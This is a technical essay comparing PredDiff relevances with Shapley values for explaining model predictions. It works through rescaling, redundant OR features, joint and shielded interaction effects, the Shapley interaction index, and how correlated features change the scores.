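Rescaling PredDiff relevances can give them the right total. In the price model, multiplying them by 70/90 gives 38.9 for size and 31.1 for location, close to the Shapley values of 40 and 30. Null players still score zero, and equal scores stay equal.

However, rescaling breaks linearity. Apart from the constant of 100, the price model's worths are the sum of two simpler lists. In the first, size adds 30 and location adds 20 independently, so the relevances are already complete and rescaling leaves them at 30 and 20. In the second, size and location add 20 together but nothing alone, so rescaling reduces their relevances from 20 each to 10 each. Adding the rescaled relevances from the two lists gives 40 for size and 30 for location, but rescaling the combined model's relevances gives 38.9 and 31.1.

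Rescaling can also change the score of a feature that has no interactions. In the earlier example, feature A has a dividend of 2 and features B, C and D have a joint dividend of 3, so the relevances add up to 11. Rescaling them to the correct total of 5 gives A a score of 10/11, although learning A adds exactly 2 regardless of which other features are known.

A more serious problem arises when the relevances add up to zero. In the three-feature example at (1, 1, −1), they are 1, 1 and −2. The scores should add up to 1, but no factor can achieve that. The results are also unusable near such a point. At (1, 1, −0.9) the factor is 3, so x₁ scores 3.3. At (1, 1, −1.1) the factor is −2, which reverses all the signs, and x₁ scores −1.8. Between the same two points, the Shapley value of x₁ only falls from 1.20 to 1.13.

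The second repair subtracts the same amount from every relevance:

$$PD_j - \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_{i} PD_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(\emptyset)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Game theorists call this rule the equal allocation of nonseparable costs. When several parties share the cost of a project, each pays the amount that leaving it out would save, and they split the remainder equally. The rule is linear, symmetric and complete, and it works even when the relevances add up to zero.

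With two features, reducing both PredDiff relevances equally until they sum to the correct total gives the Shapley values. The relevances exceed that total by the pair's dividend, so the correction subtracts half of the dividend from each relevance and leaves the other half. In the price model, the relevances fall from 50 and 40 to 40 and 30.

With more features, a dividend's excess is no longer paid only by the features that produced it. In the three-feature example at (1, 1, 1), the excess is 3, and adding a fourth feature that never changes the worth gives the following scores:

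| | PredDiff | Rescaled | Equal subtraction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 3 | 15/8 | 9/4 | 11/6 |
| **x₂** | 3 | 15/8 | 9/4 | 11/6 |
| **x₃** | 2 | 5/4 | 5/4 | 4/3 |
| **x₄ (unused)** | 0 | 0 | −3/4 | 0 |
| **Total** | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The unused feature appears to be evidence against a high prediction. With 97 unused features, each would score −0.03, and together they would offset 2.91 of the excess of 3. The three features in use would keep almost their original relevances, and the correct total would be an artefact of the number of unused features in the dataset.

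Exempting null players from the subtraction would break linearity. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a joint dividend of 2, and a separate list of worths gives feature 3 a dividend of 1. Scoring the two lists separately and adding the results gives each feature 1. In the combined list, feature 3 is no longer null, so it shares in the subtraction, and the scores become 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3. To avoid this, each dividend's excess would have to be subtracted equally from its own members' scores. That procedure gives the Shapley value, but it requires all the dividends, so it loses PredDiff's advantage of using few worths.

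### Is completeness worth having?

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* treats completeness as part of the attribution problem, which is to divide the whole difference between the prediction and a reference among the features. A seller who wants to split the 70 in the price model between size and location needs scores that satisfy completeness.

Dubey and colleagues explain that efficiency, their term for completeness, is natural for fair division, but that researchers had become interested in values that describe the prospects of different roles in a game. PredDiff relevances are closer to this second kind, which doesn't involve dividing a total. For example, if a safe needs two keys, losing either one puts the entire contents out of reach, so the two losses need not add up to what is in the safe.

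Blücher and colleagues argue that completeness is harmful when it forces interactions into single-feature scores. They prefer to report interactions separately as joint effects, which also restores the correct total. Their argument supports reporting interactions, but it doesn't favour PredDiff's single-feature scores, because interactions affect those at least as much as they affect Shapley values. Blücher and colleagues consider completeness indispensable only for linear models with independent features, where PredDiff satisfies it.

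They also blame completeness for the number of worths the Shapley value requires, many of which involve replacing most of the input and so produce off-manifold inputs. The practical concern is sound, but completeness alone doesn't require so many worths. Adding the features in one fixed order gives complete scores from only n + 1 worths, and the equal subtraction rule uses n + 2. The only worth that every complete rule needs and PredDiff doesn't is v(∅), the average prediction over real data, which requires no artificial inputs. The Shapley value needs the intermediate worths because it combines completeness with the other axioms.

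Kumar and colleagues doubt that axioms for dividing winnings can justify an explanation. In a game, it is clear who the players are, but an analyst has to decide whether two nearly identical features count as one player or two, and the choice affects the scores. They also question the reference point. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, but complete scores explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction, which may not correspond to any possible case. In the price model, the average is 100, but no flat costs 100. The same objection applies to PredDiff, because it compares the flat with averages of 120 and 130, and no flat has those prices either.

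Another of their objections does distinguish the two methods. Kumar and colleagues treat each change in the Shapley sum as a contrast between knowing and not knowing the feature. They see no clear reason why an average of all these contrasts should make a good explanation, since people consider some contrasts more meaningful than others. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, Lipton prefers to explain the wings by temperature because neither mutation was necessary.

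Suppose a model predicts 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and treats each missing feature as absent. The Shapley values are then 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, while the PredDiff relevances are 1, 0 and 0. PredDiff agrees with Lipton because it tests only whether a feature was necessary given all the others. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so in this case the methods differ only in how they divide the total.

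*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses a logical standard that leads to a different conclusion. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The paper shows that Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones, and attributes this partly to counting sets of features that don't belong in an explanation. In the beetle example, the temperature and either mutation form a minimal set, so both mutations are relevant, but PredDiff gives them zero, unlike the Shapley value. But PredDiff always gives irrelevant features zero. If replacing one feature's value changes the prediction, no set without that feature can guarantee the prediction, so the feature belongs to every minimal set.

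Some of the doubts apply equally to both methods. Kumar and colleagues take a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the average is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. Someone who wants a higher prediction might conclude that increasing x would help, but 2 is already the maximum. The PredDiff relevance is also 2, because there is only one feature, so it could mislead them in the same way.

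Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Neither result suggests that people interpret individual scores correctly just because the scores add up to the right total.

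## Redundant features and interaction effects

PredDiff can give every feature a relevance of zero even when the prediction depends on those features. The standard example is the logical OR of two bits, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If both bits are 1, the result is still certain to be 1 when either one is hidden, so each appears irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who describe this example, call the one-at-a-time approach myopic.

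Suppose both bits are fair and independent, so the average output is 3/4. At (1, 1), either bit alone guarantees an output of 1. The worths are therefore v(∅) = 3/4 and v({1}) = v({2}) = v(N) = 1. Both PredDiff relevances are 1 − 1 = 0. A bit raises the worth by 1/4 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added last, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/8. The two Shapley values sum to 1/4, the full rise from 3/4 to 1.

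At (0, 0) the error is in the opposite direction. Knowing one zero lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, and knowing the other lowers it from 1/2 to 0. Each relevance is −1/2 and each Shapley value is −3/8. The prediction is only 3/4 below the average, but the relevances add up to −1.

The pair's dividend is −1/4 in both cases. At (1, 1), each bit's own dividend is 1/4, which the pair's dividend cancels, so each bit's PredDiff attribution is zero. At (0, 0), each bit's own dividend is −1/4, so the two add up to −1/2. If the aim is to divide the total, PredDiff therefore gives too little to features that could replace each other and too much to features that are both required for the output. The bits are independent, so the redundancy comes from the model, and a better imputer would not change the zero attributions.

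### Saturated classifiers

Image classifiers can behave in the same way. In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) call a classifier saturated if several features support a class and removing some of them leaves the output unchanged. They cut a head or part of a body out of a photograph of two zebras. In four of the five networks they tested, the zebra score changed by at most 0.001. In the fifth, DenseNet, it changed by less than 0.01, and two of the three changes were increases. They reached the same conclusion when they filled the holes with random noise.

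One possible cause of the saturation is the softmax, the final step that turns a network's class scores into probabilities and flattens differences close to 1. Gu and Tresp removed it and found that some networks remained saturated. One photograph and three cuts are enough to show that the problem occurs outside logic puzzles, but not how common it is.

Blücher and colleagues consider calibration the natural remedy for saturation. When a calibrated classifier assigns predictions a probability of 90%, 90% of them are right. Calibration helps when a network is overconfident, because it moves the probabilities away from 1 and gives them room to fall. It can't help with 1 OR 1, where complete certainty is justified. It may not help much with the photograph either, because one zebra is good evidence for the class "zebra".

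Gu and Tresp instead changed the method. Their contextual prediction difference analysis keeps one feature j and removes all the others, which they call its context. The relevance of the context is v(N) − v({j}), and they divide it equally among the n − 1 features in the context. A feature's score is the sum of the shares it receives:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl[v(N) - v(\{j\})\bigr]$$

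Gu and Tresp consider a model that returns the largest of three bits, at the instance (1, 1, 0). PredDiff gives all three features a score of zero. They report scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the contextual method, but this assumes that the prediction from the third bit alone is 0. The method's definition requires averaging over the missing bits, which gives a prediction of 3/4 if those bits are fair and independent. The scores are then 1/8, 1/8 and 0.

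This removes the zeros in the example but not in the original one. With two features, the context of each is the other, so the contextual scores equal the PredDiff relevances and both bits in 1 OR 1 still score 0. Adding a third feature that the model doesn't use raises the scores of the two bits to 1/8 each. In the price model, an unused feature would score 45, compared with 60 for size and 55 for location. The method therefore violates the null player axiom, which PredDiff satisfies.

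The score r_i equals v({i})/(n − 1) plus a constant that is the same for all features, so it ranks features by their pure effects. This works well for features that are sufficient on their own but badly for features that matter only in combination. For example, the exclusive OR of two fair bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either bit alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, so both bits get the same score as a third feature that the function ignores.

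In practice, Gu and Tresp enlarge each image patch to full size and classify it with the network. This makes their method hundreds of times faster than PredDiff, but it requires a network that recognises parts of objects at different scales. They consider the method unsuitable for networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

### Main effects and joint effects

Blücher and colleagues keep the single-feature relevances and add scores for groups. They begin by splitting the model into parts. Take two features with the values x₁ and x₂ in the instance, let z₁ and z₂ be any values that could replace them, and keep all other features fixed. Then

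$$f(z_1, z_2) = f(x_1, x_2) + g_1(z_1) + g_2(z_2) + g_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

where

$$\begin{aligned}
g_1(z_1) &= f(z_1, x_2) - f(x_1, x_2) \\
g_2(z_2) &= f(x_1, z_2) - f(x_1, x_2) \\
g_{12}(z_1, z_2) &= f(z_1, z_2) - f(z_1, x_2) - f(x_1, z_2) + f(x_1, x_2)
\end{aligned}$$

This is an anchored decomposition with the instance as its anchor. The function g₁ is the change from replacing the first feature alone, and g₁₂ is the change from replacing both features minus the sum of the changes from replacing each alone. Each of the three functions is zero whenever one of its features keeps its original value.

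The next step is to compute a PredDiff relevance for each part, which is its value at the instance minus its average over the replacements. With capital letters for random replacements, this gives two main effects and a joint effect:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_1 &= f(x_1, x_2) - E[f(Z_1, x_2)] \\
M_2 &= f(x_1, x_2) - E[f(x_1, Z_2)] \\
J_{12} &= E[f(Z_1, x_2)] + E[f(x_1, Z_2)] - E[f(Z_1, Z_2)] - f(x_1, x_2)
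\end{aligned}$$

The three terms sum to f(x₁, x₂) − E[f(Z₁, Z₂)], the relevance of the two features as a group. Blücher and colleagues call this property interaction completeness. The same derivation works for two groups of features, such as two regions of an image.

For the large central flat, the main effects are the relevances of 50 and 40. The joint effect is 120 + 130 − 100 − 170 = −20, so the three effects sum to 70. The joint effect is negative even though size and location reinforce each other, because both main effects include the extra 20 from that reinforcement and the joint effect subtracts it once.

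Blücher and colleagues also define a shielded version that leaves the interaction out of the main effects. They add the joint effect to each main effect and reverse the sign of the joint effect itself. The total stays the same:

| | Size | Location | Joint effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw** | 50 | 40 | −20 | 70 |
| **Shielded** | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

With two independent features, the shielded effects equal the dividends. With more features, a feature's shielded main effect is the change from removing it when its partner has already been removed and all the other features are still present.

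The joint effect is zero for any model that is the sum of one part that doesn't use the first feature and another that doesn't use the second. For such a model, g₁₂ is zero for all replacements, so its average is zero under any distribution. Blücher and colleagues call this the no-interaction property and treat it as necessary for a sensible interaction measure.

To test the measure, they trained a random forest on data from a function of four independent features with means of zero. Two of the features, a and b, interact through the term 2 sgn(a)|b|, where sgn(a) is 1 for positive a and −1 for negative a. Feature b also contributes 3b on its own. Its raw relevance is therefore

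$$3b + 2\,\mathrm{sgn}(a)\bigl(|b| - E|b|\bigr)$$

This relevance, plotted against b, formed two branches, one for each sign of a. The shielded main effect of b was close to the straight line 3b, because sgn(a) averages to zero when a is unknown.

The shielded main effect of a still jumped at zero because the average of |b| is positive, so the sign of a affects the prediction even when b is unknown. This part of the interaction term, 2 sgn(a)E|b|, depends only on a. Only the remainder, 2 sgn(a)(|b| − E|b|), appears in the joint effect.

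### What becomes of the OR example

The table below gives the effects of OR for two fair, independent bits. Where the bits differ, the first bit's score comes before the second's.

| Input | Prediction minus average | Raw main effects | Raw joint effect | Shielded main effects | Shielded joint effect | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | 1/4 | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8, 1/8 |
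| **(1, 0)** | 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | −1/4 | 1/4, −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, −1/8 |
| **(0, 0)** | −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4 | −3/8, −3/8 |

At (1, 1) the main effects are still zero, and the raw joint effect accounts for all of the missing 1/4. Blücher and colleagues conclude that including interactions resolves the paradox. They also note that the shielded main effects have the expected signs, positive for every 1 and negative for every 0.

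The joint effects by themselves are harder to interpret. Blücher and colleagues note that AND, OR and exclusive OR have the same shielded joint effects up to a constant factor. As polynomials, AND is x₁x₂, OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and exclusive OR is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. In each case the shielded joint effect is the coefficient of x₁x₂ times (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), so the interactions differ only in size and sign, and the main effects distinguish "either" from "both".

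### Sharing credit or measuring removal

Štrumbelj and Kononenko directed their objection at the methods of 2008, which reported only single-feature scores. The objection still holds for such scores, because both bits in 1 OR 1 get a relevance of zero. The reply shows that also removing the two bits together gives a difference of 1/4, so PredDiff as a whole does not treat them as irrelevant.

But the two groups also ask different questions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko ask how much of the 1/4 to credit to each bit, and they give each bit half because the interaction would not exist without both. Blücher and colleagues report what happens when the bits are removed and leave the 1/4 undivided. A user who needs one number per bit still has to divide it, and dividing it equally gives the Shapley values.

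Each Shapley value of 1/8 is the average of two effects, since removing one bit lowers the prediction by 0 if the other is known and by 1/4 if it isn't. The additive model 1/2 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 also predicts 1 at (1, 1), averages 3/4 and has Shapley values of 1/8 each, so a user can't tell from these values whether either bit alone would have been enough. The PredDiff effects do distinguish the two models. The individual effects are 0 and 0 for OR and 1/8 and 1/8 for the additive model, while the joint effect is 1/4 for OR and 0 for the additive model. Without the joint effect, PredDiff can't distinguish OR at (1, 1) from a model that always returns 1, because the individual relevances are zero for both.

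Even the division into main and joint effects depends on a choice, that of the anchor. Blücher and colleagues discuss the function a(x₁ + x₂) + bx₁x₂ with independent features that have means of zero. With a = b = 1, the prediction at (1, 1) is 3. Three anchors give three accounts of it:

| Anchor | Main effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The instance, (1, 1)** | 2, 2 | −1 |
| **Halfway, (1/2, 1/2)** | 3/2, 3/2 | 0 |
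| **The average, (0, 0)** | 1, 1 | 1 |

Using the instance as the anchor gives the raw effects, using the average gives the shielded effects, and using the midpoint gives the Shapley values with no interaction left over. Blücher and colleagues consider the instance the only consistent anchor for PredDiff. They argue that with another anchor, the main effects would no longer match the relevances, and the model might have to process unrealistic inputs. They also argue that no other point stands out. The first reason is convincing for anyone who already wants to measure single removals. The last reason is weaker because the average also stands out, and their own shielded effects correspond to it in this example.

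When more than two features are redundant, PredDiff's main effects and pairwise joint effects can all be zero. For the OR of three fair bits that are all 1, removing any one or two leaves an output of 1, so the effects of all single bits and pairs are zero. Only the effect of the triple is nonzero, at 1 − 7/8 = 1/8, while the Shapley values are 1/24 each. With k such bits, every effect is zero except the one for all k together, which is 1/2ᵏ. An image with a dozen redundant patches could therefore produce blank maps of both relevances and pairwise interactions.

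Blücher and colleagues suggest choosing features with high relevance and looking for interactions among them or with other features. In a model of mortality risk with 79 features, they examined the pairs among the five most important features and found pronounced interactions of age with blood pressure and with sex. This approach saves a lot of computation when interacting features also have large individual scores. It would fail in the OR example, because neither bit has high relevance. A better way to find redundancy is to remove larger groups of features that a user has reason to suspect are redundant, such as all the zebras in a photograph.

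*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) also proposes reporting pairs of features alongside single features. Its method calculates a contribution for each feature and each pair, and subtracts the single-feature contributions from those of the pairs. It then puts features and pairs into one ordered list, which determines the contributions in the final explanation.

### Shapley values from joint effects

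Dividing joint effects equally gives the Shapley values for any number of features, provided that the features are independent. The proof needs a notation for larger groups. Let R(S) be the relevance of a group S, which is v(N) − v(N∖S). The effect e(S) is the part of this relevance that no smaller group inside S explains:

$$e(S) = R(S) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subsetneq S} e(T)$$

For a single feature, e({j}) is PD_j. For a pair of independent features, it is the raw joint effect. Adding up the effects of all nonempty groups gives R(N), the difference between the prediction and the average:

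$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq N} e(S) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

Blücher and colleagues write out this sum for three features, with three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. They conclude from this that PredDiff recovers completeness once it includes all interaction effects.

Since R(∅) is zero, e(S) follows the same recursion as dividends, with R in place of v. Splitting each e(S) equally among the features in S and adding up each feature's shares therefore gives the Shapley values of R.

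It remains to show that R and v have the same Shapley values. Suppose the features leave one by one instead of arriving. If the features in S have already left, the departure of j increases the total loss by

$$R(S \cup \{j\}) - R(S) = v(N \setminus S) - v(N \setminus (S \cup \{j\}))$$

This is also the change in worth when j arrives in the reversed order, after all the features outside S and before those in S. Every order has exactly one reversal, so both averages run over the same changes. Therefore

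$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{e(S)}{|S|}$$

For the size of the flat, the formula gives 50 − 20/2 = 40. For a bit in 1 OR 1, it gives 0 + (1/4)/2 = 1/8. The formula closely resembles the one with dividends, but dividends are calculated by adding features to an empty set, while effects are calculated by removing them from the complete instance.

In the three-feature example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the relevances are 3, 3 and 2. The interaction effects are −2 for the pair of x₁ and x₂, −1 for each of the other two pairs, and 1 for the triple. The relevances and interaction effects add up to the prediction, 8 − 4 + 1 = 5. The Shapley value of x₁ is 3 − 2/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, as before.

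### Stopping at pairs

The sum over all groups has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Blücher and colleagues consider the option to stop at a chosen order an advantage of PredDiff. They also noticed that joint effects often accounted for part of the difference where PredDiff and Shapley heatmaps of handwritten digits disagreed. They suggest that this might lead to an approximation of Shapley values that takes little computation, but leave the question to later work.

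With independent features, stopping after the pairs gives

$$\hat{\varphi}_j = PD_j + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k \neq j} e(\{j, k\})$$

The error of this approximation follows from the dividends. The effect of a pair is minus the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain both features. A set T that contains j includes |T| − 1 pairs with j, and each pair subtracts half of d(T) from the relevance. The approximation therefore gives d(T) a weight of 1 − (|T| − 1)/2, while the Shapley value gives it 1/|T|. The error is

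$$\varphi_j - \hat{\varphi}_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{(|T|-1)(|T|-2)}{2|T|}\, d(T)$$

It is zero if no set of more than two features has a nonzero dividend. Otherwise, it depends on the weights. The last column is for the midpoint between the pure effect and the relevance, and this midpoint is also exact for pairs.

| Number of features in T | Shapley value | PredDiff relevance | Stopping at pairs | Midpoint |
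|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **4** | 1/4 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **5** | 1/5 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |

For triples, the pairwise correction halves PredDiff's error, from 2/3 of the dividend to 1/3. For sets of four, the error stays at 3/4 but changes sign. For larger sets, the correction increases the error, which grows with the size of the set. For x₁ in the three-feature example, the corrected value is 3 − 3/2 = 3/2, which is 1/3 below the Shapley value of 11/6. For three redundant bits, the corrected value is zero.

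The midpoint has smaller errors for every set of three or more features, and with 20 features it needs only 42 worths, compared with 211 for all the single removals and pairs. Its drawback is that it uses v({j}), which requires replacing every feature except j. The pairwise approximation replaces at most two features at once, so it is attractive when good replacements for most of the input are hard to generate, provided there is reason to believe that interactions among many features are weak.

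### The Shapley interaction index

Game theorists have their own measure of how two features interact. It starts from the discrete derivative, which compares adding both features to a set S with adding them separately:

$$\delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

A positive value means that the worth rises by more when both features are added than the two separate changes would suggest. The Shapley interaction index averages this over all sets S that contain neither feature:

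$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i, j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, \delta_{ij}(S)$$

Blücher and colleagues use a version with an extra factor of 1/2, which splits the interaction equally between the entries for (i, j) and (j, i).

For independent features, the shielded joint effect is the discrete derivative for the largest S, where all other features are known. It is one term of the index, with weight 1/(n − 1), just as a relevance is one term of the Shapley value. The joint effect and the index also count dividends differently, much as a relevance and a Shapley value do. The joint effect counts the full dividend of every set T that contains both features, while the index divides each of these dividends by |T| − 1. For x₁ and x₂ in the three-feature example, the joint effect is 1 + 1 = 2 and the index is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2.

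Redundancy affects the joint effect as much as it affects the relevance. For two of three redundant bits, the shielded joint effect is zero because the third bit already guarantees the output. The Shapley interaction index detects the redundancy: the discrete derivative for the empty set is −1/8, so the index is −1/16. But computing the index requires the worths of all subsets, while computing a single joint effect requires only four worths.

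Blücher and colleagues state in their equation 14 that the shielded joint effect equals the discrete derivative for the largest S. This is correct with marginal worths, but with the conditional worths they use in that comparison, it is exact in general only if the two features are independent given all the others. The discrete derivative uses the worth v(N∖{i}), where the replacement for feature i depends on every remaining feature, including j. In the main effect of i, the replacement does not depend on j, because interaction completeness requires the same distribution for all of its terms.

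In their appendix, Blücher and colleagues calculate the discrete derivative of a model in which the two features do not interact and find a remainder that depends on how each feature predicts the other. The joint effect of the same model is zero by the no-interaction property. This contradicts the claim that equation 14 always holds, which would require the remainder to be zero too. They interpret the remainder as a failing of the Shapley interaction index and note that marginal worths would remove it.

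### Completeness when features are correlated

A model that adds two features shows how large the discrepancy can be. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. At (1, 1) the prediction is 2, and the average prediction is 0. If only one feature is known to be 1, the expected value of the other is 0.9, so the conditional worth of either feature alone is 1.9.

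Removing either feature lowers the prediction from 2 to 1.9, so each has a PredDiff relevance of 0.1. The discrete derivative is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8. Fumagalli and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction in a linear model under the conditional distribution, and it gives the same value. The main effects differ from the relevances. For the main effect of x₁, the replacement ignores x₂ and has a mean of 0, so the prediction falls from 2 to 1. Both main effects are therefore 1, and the joint effect is 1 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 0.

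There are now three ways to add the scores up:

| Single-feature scores | Interaction term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Main effects: 1 and 1** | Joint effect: 0 | 2 |
| **PredDiff relevances: 0.1 and 0.1** | Joint effect: 0 | 0.2 |
| **PredDiff relevances: 0.1 and 0.1** | Discrete derivative with its sign reversed: 1.8 | 2 |

Blücher and colleagues are right that the main and joint effects add up to the correct total. They also mention that a relevance matches the corresponding main effect except for the conditioning. This exception matters for their claim that PredDiff recovers completeness, because the conditional relevances are the scores that fail to add up, and adding the joint effect to them leaves the total at 0.2.

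This is because their equation for three features covers every feature in the model, leaving none on which the replacements could depend. The replacements therefore all come from the marginal distribution, and the effects belong to the marginal worths. Dividing these effects equally gives the marginal Shapley values. The formula for φ_j still holds for conditional worths if the effects e(S) come from conditional group relevances. In the example, this gives 0.1 + 1.8/2 = 1 for each feature. With conditional worths, the interaction terms are discrete derivatives with alternating signs, and the anchored decomposition no longer supplies them.

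No interaction measure can avoid this trade-off. The conditional relevances of the additive model sum to 0.2, so the interaction terms must contribute 1.8 to complete the total, but a measure with the no-interaction property assigns them zero. A user can either keep the conditional relevances and accept that an additive model has an interaction term reflecting redundancy in the data, or keep the no-interaction property and accept main effects that ignore correlations.

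The second option has a drawback that Blücher and colleagues criticize in Shapley values. The main effect of x₁ averages over inputs such as (−1, 1). When x₂ is 1, a value of −1 for x₁ is more than four standard deviations below its expected value, so such an input would almost never appear in the training data.

If a user examines only some of the features, the effects depend on the features left out, so a feature's main effect changes with the set examined. One example is a model that sums three such features, each pair correlated at 0.9, evaluated at (1, 1, 1). The conditional relevance of x₁ is about 0.05, because both other features help to predict x₁. In an analysis of x₁ and x₂, only x₃ helps to predict x₁, and the main effect of x₁ is 0.1. In an analysis of all three, no feature is left to predict x₁, and its main effect is 1. Both analyses use the same model, and the joint effects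 are zero in both.

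## Correlated features and the choice of distribution

When features are correlated, the scores of both methods depend on which distribution supplies the replacements for missing features. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first feature and ignores its second. Both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the instance being explained. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

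The worth of x₁ alone is 1 under either distribution, so the two versions differ only in the worth of x₂ alone. The conditional worth is 0.9, because x₁ averages 0.9 among cases with x₂ = 1. The marginal worth is 0, the average of x₁ over all cases. The scores are:

| | x₁ (used) | x₂ (ignored) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional PredDiff** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Conditional Shapley** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
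| **Marginal PredDiff** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Marginal Shapley** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both versions, the relevance of x₁ is the last term of its Shapley sum. The two terms are 1 and 0.1 with conditional worths, and 1 and 1 with marginal worths. This relation fails only if one compares a conditional relevance with a marginal Shapley value, here 0.1 with 1. This is easy to do by accident because papers usually define PredDiff with the conditional distribution, while SHAP implementations often use the marginal one.

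For any correlation ρ, the conditional scores are

$$PD_1 = x_1 - \rho x_2, \qquad PD_2 = 0, \qquad \varphi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} x_2, \qquad \varphi_2 = \tfrac{\rho}{2} x_2$$

At ρ = 0, the conditional scores match the marginal scores, which are x₁ and 0 at every correlation. As ρ approaches 1, x₂ becomes a copy of x₁, so both conditional relevances go to zero, while the conditional Shapley values go to x₁/2 each.

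The relevance x₁ − ρx₂ is the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict. Its standard deviation across instances is √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. The instance (1, 1) is an extreme illustration because x₂ predicts x₁ unusually well there. At (1, −1) with ρ = 0.9, the relevance of x₁ is 1.9, almost twice the prediction.

### Linear models

Blücher and colleagues give the conditional relevance for any linear model:

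$$PD_j = \beta_j \bigl(x_j - E[X_j \mid x_{N \setminus \{j\}}]\bigr)$$

The coefficient of j is the only one in the formula. The conditional Shapley value mixes coefficients. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, it is

$$\varphi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \varphi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

so the correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total.

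Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) study this effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1). If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, the formula gives Shapley values of 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the values for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5. The conditional relevances are 1, 2(1 − ρ) and 3(1 − ρ). Those of x₂ and x₃ keep the 2:3 ratio of their coefficients but shrink towards zero, so x₁ ends up with the highest relevance despite having the smallest coefficient.

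### What a nonzero score proves

Learning a feature's value can change the expected prediction in two ways. The model may use the value itself, or the value may change what one expects of other features still unknown. PredDiff adds each feature last, when all the others are known, so only the model's use of that feature can affect its relevance.

This gives a short proof that PredDiff never credits a feature that the model ignores. If f ignores feature j, the prediction is a function g of the other features alone, and

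$$v(N \setminus \{j\}) = E\bigl[g(x_{N \setminus \{j\}}) \mid x_{N \setminus \{j\}}\bigr] = g(x_{N \setminus \{j\}}) = v(N)$$

so PD_j = 0. The prediction is the same for every replacement value, so the result holds for any distribution and even for a badly trained imputer.

The conditional Shapley value has no such guarantee. Its earlier terms compare E[f(X) | x_S, x_j] with E[f(X) | x_S], and these can differ if j helps to predict a feature that the model uses. In the example, the first term for x₂ is 0.9 and is weighted by one half, giving a score of 0.45. The null player axiom still holds, because x₂ changes the conditional worths. With marginal worths, a feature that the model ignores never changes the worth, so its Shapley value is zero.

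PredDiff has the opposite weakness, as it can give zero relevance to a feature that the model uses. If the other features determine the value of j exactly, the conditional distribution puts all its probability on the original value x_j, so v(N∖{j}) = v(N) and PD_j = 0, however the model uses j. This happens when j is an exact copy of another feature. It also happens in a soil model whose inputs are the percentages of sand, silt and clay. Any two of them determine the third, so all three relevances are zero for every model and every soil sample.

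A nonzero conditional relevance therefore proves that the model uses the feature, but a relevance of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores it. A nonzero conditional Shapley value doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. Blücher and colleagues consider PredDiff more reliable because its positive and negative scores are guaranteed to come from the model.

A feature that the model ignores gets no relevance, but it can change the relevance of other features. If a weather model uses the temperature in Celsius, adding a column with the temperature in Fahrenheit reduces the conditional relevance of the Celsius column to zero, even if the model ignores the new column. The Shapley value of the Celsius column also changes, because the new column receives part of the credit. An analyst can avoid the zeros by removing the two columns as a group.

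### Sparse data

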